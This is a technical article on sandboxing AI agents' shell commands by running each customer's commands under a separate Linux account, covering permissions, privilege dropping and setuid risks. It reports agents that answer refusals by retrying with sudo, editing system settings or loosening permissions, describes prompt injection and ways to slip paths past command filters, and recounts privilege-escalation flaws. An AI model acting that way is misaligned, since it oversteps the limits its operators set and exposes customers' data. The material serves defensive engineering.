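# Isolating AI agents' shell commands with a separate operating-system account for each customer

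## User accounts, file permissions and a model with a shell

Since the time-sharing computers of the 1970s, operating systems have kept users' files apart on a shared machine by giving each user an account and checking that account whenever the user tries to open a file. Some services that run AI models now use the same mechanism to separate their customers' files. The models in these services work by issuing shell commands, and one machine runs commands for many customers at once. The service creates an unprivileged account for each customer and runs that customer's commands under it, in a directory that no other customer's account can open. This setup is meant only to make the operating system refuse any command that would read the wrong customer's data.

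### The agent loop

A large language model (LLM) only produces text. To make it do work on a computer, a developer connects it to a program that carries out what it writes. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from the programmer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A tool is any operation that the program offers to the model, such as searching the web or adding a calendar entry. Here the tool is a shell, a program that reads a line of text and starts the programs named in it. The usual shell on Linux is bash. The command `ls` lists a directory, and `cat` prints the contents of a file.

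Anthropic's *Bash tool*, the documentation for giving the company's Claude models a shell, describes a loop. The application sends the model a request together with the name of the tool. The model replies with a structured block containing a command, such as `ls *.py`. The application runs the command in its own bash process and sends the output, including any error messages, back to the model. The model then either asks for another command or answers in words. OpenAI's coding agent Codex works the same way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows how the text of a file read with `cat README.md` becomes part of the model's next prompt. A single user request can lead to hundreds of such calls.

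The model never touches the file system itself. The supervisor, a program between the model and the operating system, starts every command and so determines which user account it runs under. Everything a command prints goes into the model's input, so the contents of a file that the command should never have opened can end up in the model's answer to a customer.

A tenant is one customer of a service that many customers share, running on the same machines, and is often a company with many people. In *Defense in Depth*, Sankar describes an agent that answers questions by running bash commands. He isolates tenants from each other but doesn't isolate people within a tenant, because they can already see the same data. Each tenant's commands read and write files in that tenant's own directory, called the workspace.

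### UIDs, GIDs and permission bits

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the hardware. To open a file on the disk, an ordinary program must send a request to the kernel, which grants or refuses it.

The kernel uses numbers to decide whether a process (a running program) may access a file. Every process has a user ID (UID) and a group ID (GID), and may belong to further groups. These IDs are integers, according to the Linux manual's *credentials(7)*, and account names are only labels for them. Documentation from Apertis, a Linux-based system, gives the example of the accounts "root" and "backup", which the kernel handles as 0 and 34. According to the same document, a UID can stand for a person, a system facility, several people or an application. The kernel doesn't require a UID to belong to a person with a password, so a service can create one for each tenant.

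A new process inherits copies of its parent's IDs. If the supervisor starts a shell under UID 10001, every program started from that shell, directly or indirectly, also runs under 10001. The exception is a setuid program, a specially marked file that runs under its owner's identity no matter who starts it. A supervisor with administrator's rights can switch to the tenant's UID just before it runs the command.

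Each file also has an owner's UID, a GID and nine permission bits in three sets of three. The first set applies if the process's UID matches the file's owner. Otherwise, the second applies if one of the process's groups matches the file's group, and the third applies in all other cases. The bits in each set stand for reading, writing and executing, according to the Linux manual's *path_resolution(7)*. For a directory, the execute bit instead means permission to search it, that is, to pass through it to a file inside.

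Administrators write the bits as digits, counting 4 for read, 2 for write and 1 for execute or search and adding them up. The first digit after the leading zero belongs to the owner, the next to the group and the last to everyone else. For a directory, some common settings work out like this:

| Mode | Owner | Group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0755 | list, change, enter | list, enter | list, enter |
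| 0751 | list, change, enter | list, enter | enter only |
| 0750 | list, change, enter | list, enter | nothing |
| 0700 | list, change, enter | nothing | nothing |

Changing a directory's mode from 0755 to 0751 stops users outside its group from listing its contents, but they can still open any file there whose name they know or can guess, if the file's own permissions allow it. Shutting out both the group and everyone else requires 0700, which gives access only to the owner.

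File permissions don't restrict root, the administrator account, which has UID 0. On traditional Unix, according to the Linux manual's *capabilities(7)*, processes with that UID bypass all of the kernel's permission checks, while all other processes undergo them in full. Root has this power because somebody has to be able to back up everyone's files and repair their permissions. Linux has since divided root's authority into separate powers called capabilities, but a process running as root ordinarily still holds the one that overrides the file checks. Dennis Ritchie, one of the two creators of Unix, thought the arrangement a flaw, and in *On the Security of UNIX* (1977) he called the very notion of a super-user a "blemish on any protection scheme". Supervisors often run as root, and if one passes its own identity on to the model's commands, the permission bits won't restrict any of them.

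### One account for every customer

Suppose a service avoids that mistake and runs all commands under a single unprivileged account, UID 990. It keeps each customer's workspace in a directory named after the customer's number, with owner-only permissions. A model working for customer 1041 transposes two digits and issues `cat /srv/work/1014/invoices.csv`.

The command succeeds because the process runs as UID 990, which owns the directory, and the owner's bits allow everything. The kernel doesn't check the customer number, so it cannot detect that the request was made for the wrong customer. The invoices go into the model's input and perhaps into its reply. Tightening the modes would not help, since 0700 is the strictest mode that leaves a workspace usable and the same UID owns every workspace.

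According to Apertis, Windows 95 offered password logins but did not support file systems with permissions for individual users, so anyone who logged in could read everyone else's files. Similarly, a service that uses one shared operating-system account for all its customers may authenticate them carefully and still leave their files open to one another.

With an account for each tenant, the same mistake makes `cat` print "Permission denied", because customer 1041's commands run as UID 10001 and the other workspace belongs to UID 10002. The supervisor returns that line to the model like any other output.

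### An erring model, a steered model and a hostile tenant

How much protection a service needs depends on where the bad command comes from. The mildest case is an accident. The model writes a wrong tenant identifier, either made up or left over from earlier in the conversation, or it dumps its environment variables while debugging. Most such errors are ordinary commands with the wrong path. If the system refuses the command, the model receives the refusal as text and may well try another way to reach the same file.

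Prompt injection is a worse threat. Text in the data that a model reads steers it into acting for someone other than its user, and the writer of that text does not need an account with the service. NVIDIA's AI Red Team calls it the primary threat to coding agents in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, and lists code repositories, pull requests and project histories among the places such text can appear. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that injection works because the developer's instructions, the user's request, tool output and file contents all reach one model, which cannot tell them apart. A steered model's commands serve the attacker's purpose, which may include getting round the defences. The attacker still has to act through a model that may not cooperate, and needs a way to get the data back out.

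The most severe case is a customer who attacks deliberately. This customer has a valid account and a workspace, can send repeated requests, and can have the model write and run whole programs. For the purposes of isolation, a customer who can run commands through the model might as well have a login on the machine.

Sankar considers this last case the least likely for his own service, where every user logs in before reaching the agent. He expects the model to go wrong by itself or to follow injected text. But he and his colleagues designed their defences as if intent made no difference, and Pirch and colleagues go further, treating the model as an ordinary operating system treats an untrusted user. Intent makes no difference to a direct attempt on an owner-only directory, because the kernel compares the same numbers whoever thought of the command. It matters for everything else on the machine,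 because a hostile tenant can spend weeks looking for a flaw in the kernel or a copy of the file that somebody left readable in another directory, while an erring model will rarely find either.

### Checking the text of a command

In a seemingly simpler alternative, the supervisor could check the text of each command before running it and reject any that mentions another tenant's directory. Sankar's system does this with patterns that match other tenants' identifiers and paths outside the workspace, but he calls such checks "inherently incomplete".

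A filter that checks the text of a command cannot reliably determine what the command will do, because a shell is a programming language. A command can hold parts of a path in variables, which the shell joins only as it runs, or it can carry the path in an encoded form such as base64 and decode it on the way. The forbidden name then never appears in the text that the filter checks. Adding patterns for known disguises catches only those disguises, and no filter can solve the problem by analysis, because it is impossible in general to work out in advance what an arbitrary program will open.

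A list of permitted commands works better than a list of forbidden ones, and Anthropic recommends it. Its sample check allows nine commands and rejects shell operators that stand as separate words, but it misses operators written without spaces around them. The documentation calls the check "a tripwire for obvious mistakes, not an enforcement boundary" and names isolation in a container or virtual machine as the real control. One of the nine commands is `cat`, and the check does not examine paths, so it would allow the mistake with the transposed digits. A developer could restrict the model to a few fixed commands with literal file names, all inside the workspace. That might work, but the model would no longer have a useful shell.

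Even a perfect reading of the command would miss what happens after it starts. The command that runs a test suite may be only two words long, but it executes whatever code the test files contain. NVIDIA makes the same objection, noting that an application can neither see nor restrict what a subprocess does after starting it. Li and colleagues found a related gap when they tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, three agents that programmers run on their own machines. The access checks were built into individual tools, so a write that the file-editing tool had refused succeeded through the shell.

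The kernel checks access at a better point than a filter does, when a process asks to open a file. By then the shell has joined the variables and decoded the text, so the kernel can use the actual path and UID. It makes the same check for a process five steps removed from the original command. Filters are still useful, to a lesser degree, as an early warning. Sankar expects his to block nothing in normal operation, so a single blocked command is a reason to investigate.

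### From time-sharing Unix to Android

Unix kernels have kept users' files separate almost from the start. In July 1974 Ritchie and Thompson, in *The UNIX Time-Sharing System*, described a system that gave every user a unique number, marked each file with its owner's number, and kept separate permissions for the owner and for everyone else. Group permissions had been added by 1977, when Ritchie conceded that nobody had developed Unix with security in mind. He judged its protection of files against unauthorised reading "(almost) adequate" in theory, and said the difficulty lay in using it carefully. These accounts represented people, but Android gave each app its own UID and directory. Desktop systems, as *The Android Platform Security Model (2023)* (2019) recounts, had run every app under the UID of the person at the keyboard. On Android, an app could no longer read another app's private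 files merely because the same person had installed both. App directories had mode 0751 until Android tightened the default to 0700, and an app could still open its own files to everyone, by accident or otherwise. Android's official documentation, *Application Sandbox*, still describes the design as resting on "decades-old UNIX-style user separation", but it also lists layers added since, including rules that an app cannot relax for its own files and a filter on the requests an app may make of the kernel.

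## Moving a command from root to a tenant's account

Android creates an account for every app and starts the app under it. A service that runs a model's commands has to do both itself. Commands started by a root supervisor inherit root's identity by default, so the service uses privilege dropping, in which a process permanently gives up root's identity and powers before it runs untrusted code. This takes several requests to the kernel, and an error in any of them can leave the command with part of root's access.

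### Creating the account

For customer 1041, the supervisor could create the account like this:

```
useradd --uid 10001 --user-group --shell /usr/sbin/nologin tenant_1041
```

The `--user-group` option creates a group for this account alone, normally with the same number as the account. The `--shell` option sets the login shell, the program that a service such as SSH starts when somebody logs in. Sankar sets it to `/usr/sbin/nologin` for all his tenant accounts, which prints a refusal and exits. The supervisor can still run bash under the account, because the kernel ignores the login shell when a process changes its UID. Sankar creates each account on the tenant's first request and keeps it for as long as the container runs, since `useradd` is slow compared with a request.

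### Real, effective and saved UIDs

A process has three UIDs, as Chen, Wagner and Dean explain in *Setuid Demystified* (2002). The real UID identifies the owner of the process. The kernel uses the effective UID for most access decisions. The saved UID stores an earlier effective UID, so a process can give up an identity and take it back later. Linux adds a fourth UID for file access, which normally follows the effective UID. To drop root permanently, a process must set the real, effective and saved UIDs to nonzero values.

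| Call made by a root process | Real | Effective | Saved | Can it return to root? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `seteuid(10001)` | 0 | 10001 | 0 | yes |
| `setresuid(10001, 10001, 10001)` | 10001 | 10001 | 10001 | no |

After `seteuid` alone, the process looks unprivileged, but any code running in it can switch back to root. Bash would do this automatically before running the model's command. When it starts with different real and effective UIDs, it sets the effective UID to the real one, which here is still root.

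### Groups first, then the user

The supervisor creates a child process, which begins as a copy of itself. The child changes its own identity, while the supervisor stays root for the next request. In C, the child makes these calls:

```
setgroups(0, NULL);
setresgid(10001, 10001, 10001);
setresuid(10001, 10001, 10001);
execve("/bin/bash", arguments, environment);
```

`setgroups` removes the child from its supplementary groups, the groups it belongs to besides its main one. `setresgid` sets the real, effective and saved GIDs, and `setresuid` does the same for the UIDs. `execve` then replaces the supervisor's code in the child with bash.

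The child has to change its groups before its UID because only a privileged process may change groups freely. If it gave up UID 0 first, both group calls would fail. The command would then run as UID 10001 but still belong to root's groups, so it could read, for example, a configuration file owned by root with group root and mode 0640.

Dropping the UID before the GID can also leave a program able to regain its old group privileges without any call failing. Chen and colleagues describe a program with real GID 200 and saved GID 0 that drops its UID first and then calls `setgid(200)`. The call succeeds but changes only the effective GID. The saved GID is still 0, so anyone who takes over the program can switch back to it.

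Their paper left out supplementary groups. *The Murky Issue of Changing Process Identity* (Tsafrir, da Silva and Wagner, 2008) added them in a procedure that sets the supplementary groups, then the GIDs, then the UIDs, and finally reads everything back to compare it with the target. Setting the supplementary groups before the GIDs matters on FreeBSD, whose kernel kept the effective GID as the first entry in the same list, so a later `setgroups` call overwrote it. On Linux the two group calls can come in either order. The paper also warns against changing identity while other threads of the same program are running. A child process created for a single command has only one thread, so it avoids this problem.

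### Calls that fail

If a program running as root tries to switch to another account and ignores a failure, it carries on as root. Android's debugging daemon, adb, had this flaw. It started as root and then switched to an unprivileged account called shell. At that time, Linux refused such a switch if the account had already reached its process limit. According to *RageAgainstTheCage adb* (Thomas, 2013), adb didn't check the return code of `setuid`, so a user of the shell account could reach the limit to make the call fail, and adb stayed root. The flaw affected Android versions 1.6 to 2.2. Sebastian Krahmer found it on 21 August 2010, and the developers fixed it six days later. In *Bug in bash <= 4.3*, McVittie (2014) recognised the same class of error in bash.

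According to the manual page *setuid(2)*, reaching the process limit has not made the call fail since Linux 3.1. The call can still fail if the kernel is short of memory for its own records, or if the UID doesn't exist in the container's user namespace, which gives the container its own numbering of users. The manual page calls it "a grave security error" not to check for failure, and *setresuid(2)* has the same warning.

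Checking the return code isn't always enough. The older call `setuid` changes all three UIDs for a privileged process but only the effective UID for any other, and it returns success in both cases. Tsafrir and colleagues looked for a new vulnerability of this kind and found one in the first program they examined, the mail server Exim. In some configurations, an attacker who took over Exim after it had supposedly dropped its privileges permanently could recover them and read all the mail on the system. The mail server Sendmail had earlier failed in a similar way because a kernel bug let a user take away the capability `setuid` relied on, so the call returned success but left the saved UID at 0.

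`setresuid` avoids this ambiguity because the programmer gives all three values and the kernel changes either all of them or none. Chen and colleagues still advise a program to try to regain root after the drop, and to treat success as an error. OpenSSH adopted this advice, according to a presentation on OpenBSD's site. If a check fails, Tsafrir and colleagues recommend aborting the process instead of returning an error code, since a drop that stops halfway leaves the process with a mixture of two identities. In *The UNIX Process Identity Crisis*, Dittmer later challenged some earlier claims about these calls and asked whether the POSIX standard was really broken. The dispute matters little for a supervisor that runs only on Linux and can use `setresuid`.

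### runuser, sudo, setpriv and a setuid helper

Most services can use an existing tool for all this. Sankar's supervisor uses `runuser`, which only root may run. `runuser` opens a session through PAM, the configurable system that Linux uses for logins, which can apply settings such as resource limits. Where a service doesn't need a session, *runuser(1)* recommends `setpriv` instead. Since version 2.38, `runuser` has reset several resource limits, so a supervisor that limits a command's memory or open files before calling it should check that the limits still hold afterwards.

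A supervisor that uses `sudo` doesn't have to run as root. A proposal on GitHub would use `sudo` to separate the users of Open Terminal, which gives people on the chat platform Open WebUI a shell. The service runs under an ordinary account that may run anything through `sudo` without a password. That account effectively has root's powers, and so does any command that runs under it by mistake, since the command can also call `sudo`.

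A small setuid program can switch accounts with less authority. PyPI's *A⁴U²* describes a tool for programmers who want to run an agent under a separate account on their own computer. The tool compiles a helper with the agent's UID and GID built in, makes root its owner, and sets its mode to 4750. The leading 4 is the setuid bit, and the remaining digits let one group run the helper and deny access to everyone else. The helper switches only to the agent's account, so a caller can't request root.

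The helper sits in the agent's home directory, so the agent could replace it with another program, which would then run under the identity of the programmer who called it. The tool therefore compares the helper's hash with a stored value before each run. A service would do better to keep such a helper in a directory where no tenant can write.

| Tool | Who can use it | Does it work if the supervisor can't gain privileges from setuid programs? | Environment it passes on by default |
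|---|---|---|---|
| `runuser` | root | yes | the supervisor's, with a few variables replaced |
| `sudo` | accounts named in its rules | only if the supervisor is already root | a reduced one, depending on configuration |
| `setpriv` | root, or a process with the right capabilities | yes | the supervisor's |
| A⁴U² helper | members of one group | no | `LANG`, `TERM` and any variables the caller names |

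The third column matters because many container platforms can disable setuid for everything in a container. A root supervisor can still use `runuser` or `setpriv` under that restriction.

Whichever tool the supervisor uses, it should pass the model's command to the kernel as one separate argument, with no privileged shell in between. Published examples often show the command in quotation marks at the end of a line of shell. If the supervisor builds that line as text and gives it to a shell running as root, a quotation mark in the model's command can end the quoted part early, and the root shell will execute the rest.

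### A complete setpriv command

The following command covers most of the drop for customer 1041. `$COMMAND` stands for the model's text.

```
setpriv --reuid=10001 --regid=10001 --clear-groups \
  --inh-caps=-all --bounding-set=-all --no-new-privs \
  --pdeathsig=KILL --reset-env \
  env --chdir=/srv/work/1041 SHELL=/bin/bash \
  bash -c "$COMMAND"
```

| Part | Effect |
|---|---|
| `--reuid=10001` | sets the real and effective UIDs, and the saved UID with them |
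| `--regid=10001` | does the same for the GIDs |
| `--clear-groups` | removes all supplementary groups |
| `--inh-caps=-all` | empties the set of capabilities that a process can carry into certain specially marked programs |
| `--bounding-set=-all` | empties the set that limits which capabilities a program file can confer |
| `--no-new-privs` | stops setuid programs and similar files from adding privileges |
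| `--pdeathsig=KILL` | has the kernel kill this process if its parent dies |
| `--reset-env` | clears the environment except `TERM`, then sets basic variables for the new account |
| `env --chdir=… SHELL=/bin/bash` | enters the workspace and names a usable shell |
| `bash -c "$COMMAND"` | runs the model's command |

The `SHELL` setting overrides the value that `--reset-env` takes from the account's entry, which is `/usr/sbin/nologin`. Without the override, programs that use `SHELL` to open a shell would run `nologin` and get only its refusal.

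If any option fails, `setpriv` exits with status 127 without starting the program, according to *setpriv(1)* (Lutomirski, 2026). This is the right behaviour for a supervisor, although bash also returns 127 when it can't find a command. Many small container images contain BusyBox, a compact replacement for the standard tools. The usage text in BusyBox's source code, which Missing Link Electronics hosts, lists `setpriv` options for capabilities and `--no-new-privs` but none for changing the UID, so these images need the full version of `setpriv` from the util-linux package.

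### What survives the change of UID

Changing the UID affects what the process may open from then on, but the process keeps much of what the supervisor already had.

Environment variables are the most likely source of a leak. A supervisor's environment often contains the key for the model's API or a database password, and a command that prints the environment puts those secrets in the model's input. After `--reset-env`, the supervisor can add back only the variables the command needs. Sankar passes a tenant identifier, the workspace path, an address for API calls and a request identifier, but no access tokens.

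A process uses a file descriptor, which is a number, to refer to a file or connection it has already opened. The kernel doesn't check permissions again each time the process reads from it. If the command inherits the supervisor's descriptor for another tenant's file, it can read that file despite its new UID. `setpriv` has no option to prevent this. Except for the three descriptors used for input, output and errors, the supervisor should mark its descriptors close-on-exec so that the kernel closes them when bash starts.

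An inherited working directory can let the tenant account open files that it can't reach by their full paths. Suppose the supervisor was started in `/root/app`, where `/root` has mode 0700 and `app` has mode 0755. The tenant account can't open `/root/app/config.json` because it can't pass through `/root`. But it can open `config.json` if the file's own permissions allow it, since the kernel starts from the current directory and doesn't check `/root`. Both `runuser` and `setpriv` keep the working directory by default. In the command above, `env` changes to the workspace after the switch to the tenant account, so the kernel also checks that the account can enter it.

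A shared terminal is a risk mainly when somebody starts the supervisor by hand, since a background service normally has no terminal. On Linux, a process can use the TIOCSTI request to place characters in its terminal's input as if a person had typed them. A command that shares root's terminal could use it to leave text for root's shell to execute. The `-c` option of `runuser` prevents this by starting a new session with no controlling terminal, and `--pty` prevents it by creating a separate terminal. The `-c` in Sankar's command line comes after `bash`, so it is an option of bash and doesn't start a new session. A supervisor that uses `setpriv` should start a new session itself when it creates the child.

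When all three of a process's UIDs change from 0 to other numbers, the kernel clears the capabilities that the process can use immediately, according to the Linux manual. It doesn't clear the inheritable set or the bounding set, which affect capabilities only when the process starts another program. The command above empties both because the bounding set doesn't restrict inheritable capabilities. Android's developers later restricted adb's bounding set too. Their change, in source code hosted by the e Foundation, removes most capabilities from the set but keeps the ones for changing UIDs and GIDs because other tools on the phone need them.

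A command can start a background process that keeps running under the tenant's UID after the request ends. `--pdeathsig` doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to the bash process and takes effect only when bash's parent dies. Killing bash's process group misses any process that has moved to its own session. The supervisor can put each request into a control group, a kernel grouping that an unprivileged process can't leave by itself, and kill the whole group when the request ends. If a tenant never has two requests running at once, killing every process with the tenant's UID also works.

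Sankar describes cleaning up workspaces, request records and accounts, but he doesn't mention processes. In his system, a leftover process would soon lose access to the company's APIs because a proxy rejects expired request identifiers, but it could still read the same tenant's later workspaces. It would expose one customer to another only if the service gave its UID to a new customer while it was still running.

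### Setuid programs as a way back to root

A command that has correctly dropped from root to a tenant's account still has one ordinary route back to root, through setuid-root programs. Linux systems usually come with several, such as `su`, `passwd` and often `sudo`, and the command can start any that its permissions allow. The program then runs as root with every capability in the bounding set. It should do only a narrow task for its caller, but a flaw in it can give the caller root.

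Sudo had such a flaw until June 2025. Miller (2025), sudo's maintainer, writes in *CVE-2025-32463* that an attacker could use the `--chroot` option to run any command as root, even from an account that sudo's rules didn't mention. Debian's *CVE-2025-32463* explains that sudo was reading a system configuration file from a directory that the user controlled. Mirch (2025) confirms in *Vulnerability advisory* that any unprivileged local user could exploit the flaw. Attackers reportedly exploited it, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of CVE-2025-32463 in the Sudo Command-line Utility*.

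The flaw affected sudo versions 1.9.14 to 1.9.17 and was fixed in 1.9.17p1. Debian also lists its patched package of 1.9.16p2 as fixed, so the version number alone doesn't show whether a system is safe. On a host with tenant accounts, an affected copy of sudo would have let any tenant access every customer's files, even if the service itself never used sudo.

The no_new_privs flag blocks this route. Once a process has it, starting a setuid program no longer changes the UID, so sudo would run as UID 10001 and couldn't become root. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*, the flag also stops setgid programs and files with capabilities from granting privileges. All child processes inherit the flag, and no process can remove it. It therefore also protects against undiscovered flaws in setuid programs.

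Emptying the bounding set isn't a substitute. A setuid-root program would start without capabilities but would still run as UID 0, and root owns most of the system's files. An attacker who controlled the program couldn't directly open another tenant's 0700 directory, but could alter a program that the supervisor later runs with full privileges.

The flag works only if every process under the tenant's UID has it. If an administrator opens a debugging shell under the tenant account without the flag, and bash reads a start-up file that the tenant has written, the tenant's code runs in a process that can still use setuid programs. The flag also doesn't prevent a process from receiving an open descriptor from another process. It can stop SELinux or AppArmor, which add further access rules, from applying a stricter profile when a program starts, so a service that relies on them has to test the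 combination. Nor can it repair kernel flaws, such as the one Antipov (2026) reports in *На диске всё чисто, а root уже взяли*, which lets an attacker alter the copy of a setuid program held in memory.

It also makes sense to remove unneeded setuid programs from the image. Running `find / -xdev -type f -perm /6000` as root lists the setuid and setgid files on the main file system, and a tenant's shell rarely needs any of them.

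### The component that keeps root

This method can't remove root from the service altogether, because some component has to start each command under a different account. That component doesn't need all of root's powers, though. According to the manual page published by Arch Linux, the Linux capability CAP_SETUID lets a process change UIDs, and CAP_SETGID lets it change GIDs and the supplementary group list. Emptying the capability bounding set requires a third, CAP_SETPCAP.

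Giving the supervisor only these capabilities helps less than it seems if an attacker takes it over. A process with CAP_SETUID can switch to any UID, including 0. Even if other restrictions made UID 0 useless, the attacker could switch to each tenant's UID in turn and read every workspace as its owner.

The more useful step is to make the privileged component small. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, call this approach privilege separation, in which parts of one application run with different levels of privilege so that a programming error in an unprivileged part doesn't immediately give an attacker root. Sankar's design doesn't go this far, because a single Node.js process running as root both coordinates the agent and contains the proxy for API calls. Tenant commands are meant to send requests to that proxy, so a serious bug in how it reads those requests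 would be a bug in a root process.

A service could instead run the proxy and the code that talks to the model under an unprivileged account, and run only a short launcher as root. The launcher would accept a tenant's UID and a command. It would still run the command if the unprivileged code sent the wrong tenant's UID, so an attacker who controlled that code could run commands as any customer. But the launcher can reject every UID outside the tenant range, which prevents the attacker from gaining root.

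## Which files a tenant's command can open

Customer 1041's bash process runs as UID 10001 and GID 10001, with no supplementary groups and no capabilities. Those IDs, together with the owner, group and mode of each directory and file, determine what the model's command can open.

### How the kernel resolves a path

A program opens a file by giving the kernel a path, such as `/srv/work/1014/invoices.csv`. The kernel starts at the process's root directory if the path begins with a slash, and otherwise at the process's working directory. Brown's *Pathname lookup* describes the kernel's code as a loop that checks whether the process has search permission on the directory it has reached, moves on by one name and repeats. If any check fails, the kernel stops and returns the error "Permission denied". When it reaches the file, it checks whether the file's own permissions allow the kind of access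 the program wants. A directory that the process can't search therefore blocks every path through it, whatever the permissions on the files below it.

At each step the kernel uses only one of the three sets of permission bits (owner, group or everyone else). If a file has mode 0604 and group 500, a process in group 500 that doesn't own the file can't read it, because the kernel uses the group's bits, which are empty. The bits for everyone else do allow reading, but they apply only to processes that neither own the file nor belong to its group.

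A process with certain capabilities can open a file even if the permission bits don't allow it. According to the Linux manual, CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH lets a process read any file and search any directory, and CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE lets a process bypass practically all permission checks on files.

### UID 10001 tries to read a file of UID 10002

In the example with the transposed digits, the model working for customer 1041 issues `cat /srv/work/1014/invoices.csv`. The kernel takes these steps:

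| Directory or file | Owner and group | Mode | Bits that apply to UID 10001 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/` | 0, 0 | 0755 | everyone else: read, search | continues |
| `/srv` | 0, 0 | 0755 | everyone else: read, search | continues |
| `/srv/work` | 0, 0 | 0711 | everyone else: search | continues |
| `/srv/work/1014` | 10002, 10002 | 0700 | everyone else: nothing | "Permission denied" |
| `invoices.csv` | 10002, 10002 | 0644 | not checked | not reached |

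The file's own mode would have let anyone read it. Many programs create files with mode 0644 by default, so in practice the directory's permissions provide most of the protection. The kernel also returns the same error whether or not `invoices.csv` exists, because it never looks up the name.

With other modes on `/srv/work/1014`, UID 10001 could do more:

| Mode of the directory | List its names | Enter it | Read a file with mode 0644 | Read a file with mode 0600 |
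|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0755 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 0711 | no | yes | yes, if it knows the name | no |
| 0700 | no | no | no | no |

Mode 0711 is a poor choice for a workspace because a model can easily guess names like `README.md` or `.env`. It suits the shared parent `/srv/work`, where it lets every account pass through but not list the other customers' numbers.

Tenants must not be able to write to the parent directory that holds the workspaces. A process that can write to a directory can rename the entries in it, whatever permissions those entries have (the sticky bit, a setting used on temporary directories, limits this). A tenant could then rename another customer's workspace and put its own directory at the original path, and the supervisor might write the other customer's next upload there.

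### Relative paths and symbolic links

Filters that check the text of a command have to watch for `../`, which means the parent directory, but the kernel needs no special rule for it. If a command running in `/srv/work/1041` tries to open `../1014/invoices.csv`, the kernel goes up to `/srv/work`, looks up `1014` and denies access because the command's account has no permission to search that directory. Adding more `../` doesn't get around this check, because the parent of the root directory is the root directory itself.

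A symbolic link is a small file that contains another path. A process running as UID 10001 can create one in its own workspace that points to customer 1014's invoices, since making a link requires no access to its target. When `cat` opens the link, the kernel follows the stored path, checks permissions using the IDs of the `cat` process, and stops at the same closed directory. The link is dangerous only when a program with more privileges, such as a backup job running as root, follows it.

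### Permissions apply at opening

Tightening a mode doesn't end access that has already begun, because the kernel doesn't repeat its check for an open descriptor.

Suppose `/srv/work/1014` had mode 0755 by mistake, and a process running as UID 10001 opened `invoices.csv` there. After an administrator changes the mode to 0700, the process can keep reading the file through its open descriptor, including anything customer 1014 later adds. If the process's working directory is `/srv/work/1014/reports`, it can also open more files there if that subdirectory's mode allows it, as in the earlier example of `/root/app`. An administrator who corrects the mode should therefore also kill the other tenants' running processes.

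### What the guarantee depends on

With a workspace at 0700, no other tenant's command can open a path that leads through it. This holds only under several conditions.

Every tenant needs a different UID, since the operating system treats two accounts with the same UID as one owner. Files keep their owner's UID after an administrator deletes the account, so a new customer given that UID would own any files the old customer left behind. Services that share a storage volume between machines must give each tenant the same UID on every machine.

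Tenants shouldn't share a group. If all tenant accounts belong to a common group such as `users`, a workspace with mode 0700 is still closed to other tenants, but changing it to 0750 opens it to every customer. *Admin Hardening Options*, a guide to running coding agents on shared research computers, avoids this by giving each agent account a private group and adding only the agent's human user to it. However, the guide sets its sample workspace to mode 2775. The last digit lets every account on the machine list and enter the workspace, unless the permissions on a parent directory prevent it. (The leading 2 makes new files inherit the directory's group.) The separate UID still protects the human user's private files from the agent, but it doesn't make the agent's workspace private.

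The directory must not have an access control list that lets anyone else in. Such a list gives permissions to additional named users or groups, and the same guide uses one to let agents read a laboratory's shared data. On ordinary Linux file systems, the middle digit of the mode limits what these extra entries can grant. If a directory shows 0700, any extra entries therefore grant nothing, while a directory whose list admits UID 10001 would show something like 0750. `getfacl` prints the whole list.

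The command must also hold no capability that overrides the file checks or indirectly gives the same access, as CAP_FOWNER does by letting a process change the modes of other users' files. On many systems an unprivileged process can create a user namespace in which it counts as root and holds every capability. This doesn't open other tenants' workspaces, because those capabilities override permissions only on files whose owner and group are mapped into the namespace, and an unprivileged process can normally map only its own user and group.

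No process outside the tenant's account should pass an open file descriptor to a process inside it. A process can inherit descriptors from the supervisor or receive them over a local socket from any program that sends them.

Finally, there must be no less protected path to the same files. A directory's mode controls only access through that directory, so a backup copy or a second name for the same file elsewhere has only the protection of its own location. Mounting a volume can also undo the setting. After a mount, the path refers to the top directory of the new volume, according to the Linux manual. If a service sets `/srv/work/1014` to 0700 and then mounts customer 1014's disk there, the kernel uses the mode of the disk's top directory, which may well be 0755. The service has to set the mode after mounting.

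### An agent that opens its own workspace

Unix file permissions are discretionary: a file's owner decides who else may use it. Each tenant's account owns its workspace, so any command run under that account can change the workspace's permissions. For example, `chmod 0755 /srv/work/1041` lets every other tenant list customer 1041's directory and read most of its files.

This can easily happen by accident. `chmod -R 777 .` is a common but usually bad fix for permission errors, and models have learned it from the same forums people use. *Security Policy*, from the same project as *Admin Hardening Options*, reports, without giving figures, that an agent unaware of its restrictions typically reacts to a refusal by trying to repair its environment, for instance by rerunning the command with `sudo` or editing system settings. An attacker could also use prompt injection to make the agent run the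 `chmod` command. A hostile tenant on the same host could then collect the files without customer 1041's agent sending anything over the network.

The service can prevent this by putting the workspace inside a directory that root owns and only the tenant's private group may enter:

```
install -d -o root -g 10001 -m 0710 /srv/work/1041
install -d -o 10001 -g 10001 -m 0700 /srv/work/1041/files
```

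| Directory | Owner and group | Mode | UID 10001 | UID 10002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/srv/work/1041` | 0, 10001 | 0710 | may pass through, as a member of the group | nothing |
| `/srv/work/1041/files` | 10001, 10001 | 0700 | may do anything, including change the mode | can't reach it |

Customer 1041's commands now work in `files`. Even if they set its mode to 0777, UID 10002 still can't pass through the directory above it. The tenant account can't change the upper directory's mode because root owns that directory, and it can't rename or replace the directory because root also owns `/srv/work`. This depends on group 10001 staying private, since any other account in the group could also pass through. The supervisor has to start commands in `files`, so the `setpriv` command shown earlier would need `--chdir=/srv/work/1041/files`.

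This arrangement fully protects against a careless `chmod`, but a command can still expose data to other tenants, for example by copying a file to a directory that all accounts share or by sending an open file descriptor to another tenant's process.

### Landlock

A root-owned parent directory protects one workspace from all other accounts. Landlock, part of Linux since version 5.13, instead limits which files a particular process may open, regardless of who owns them. Any process can apply it to itself without root, unless the system's administrator has left it disabled.

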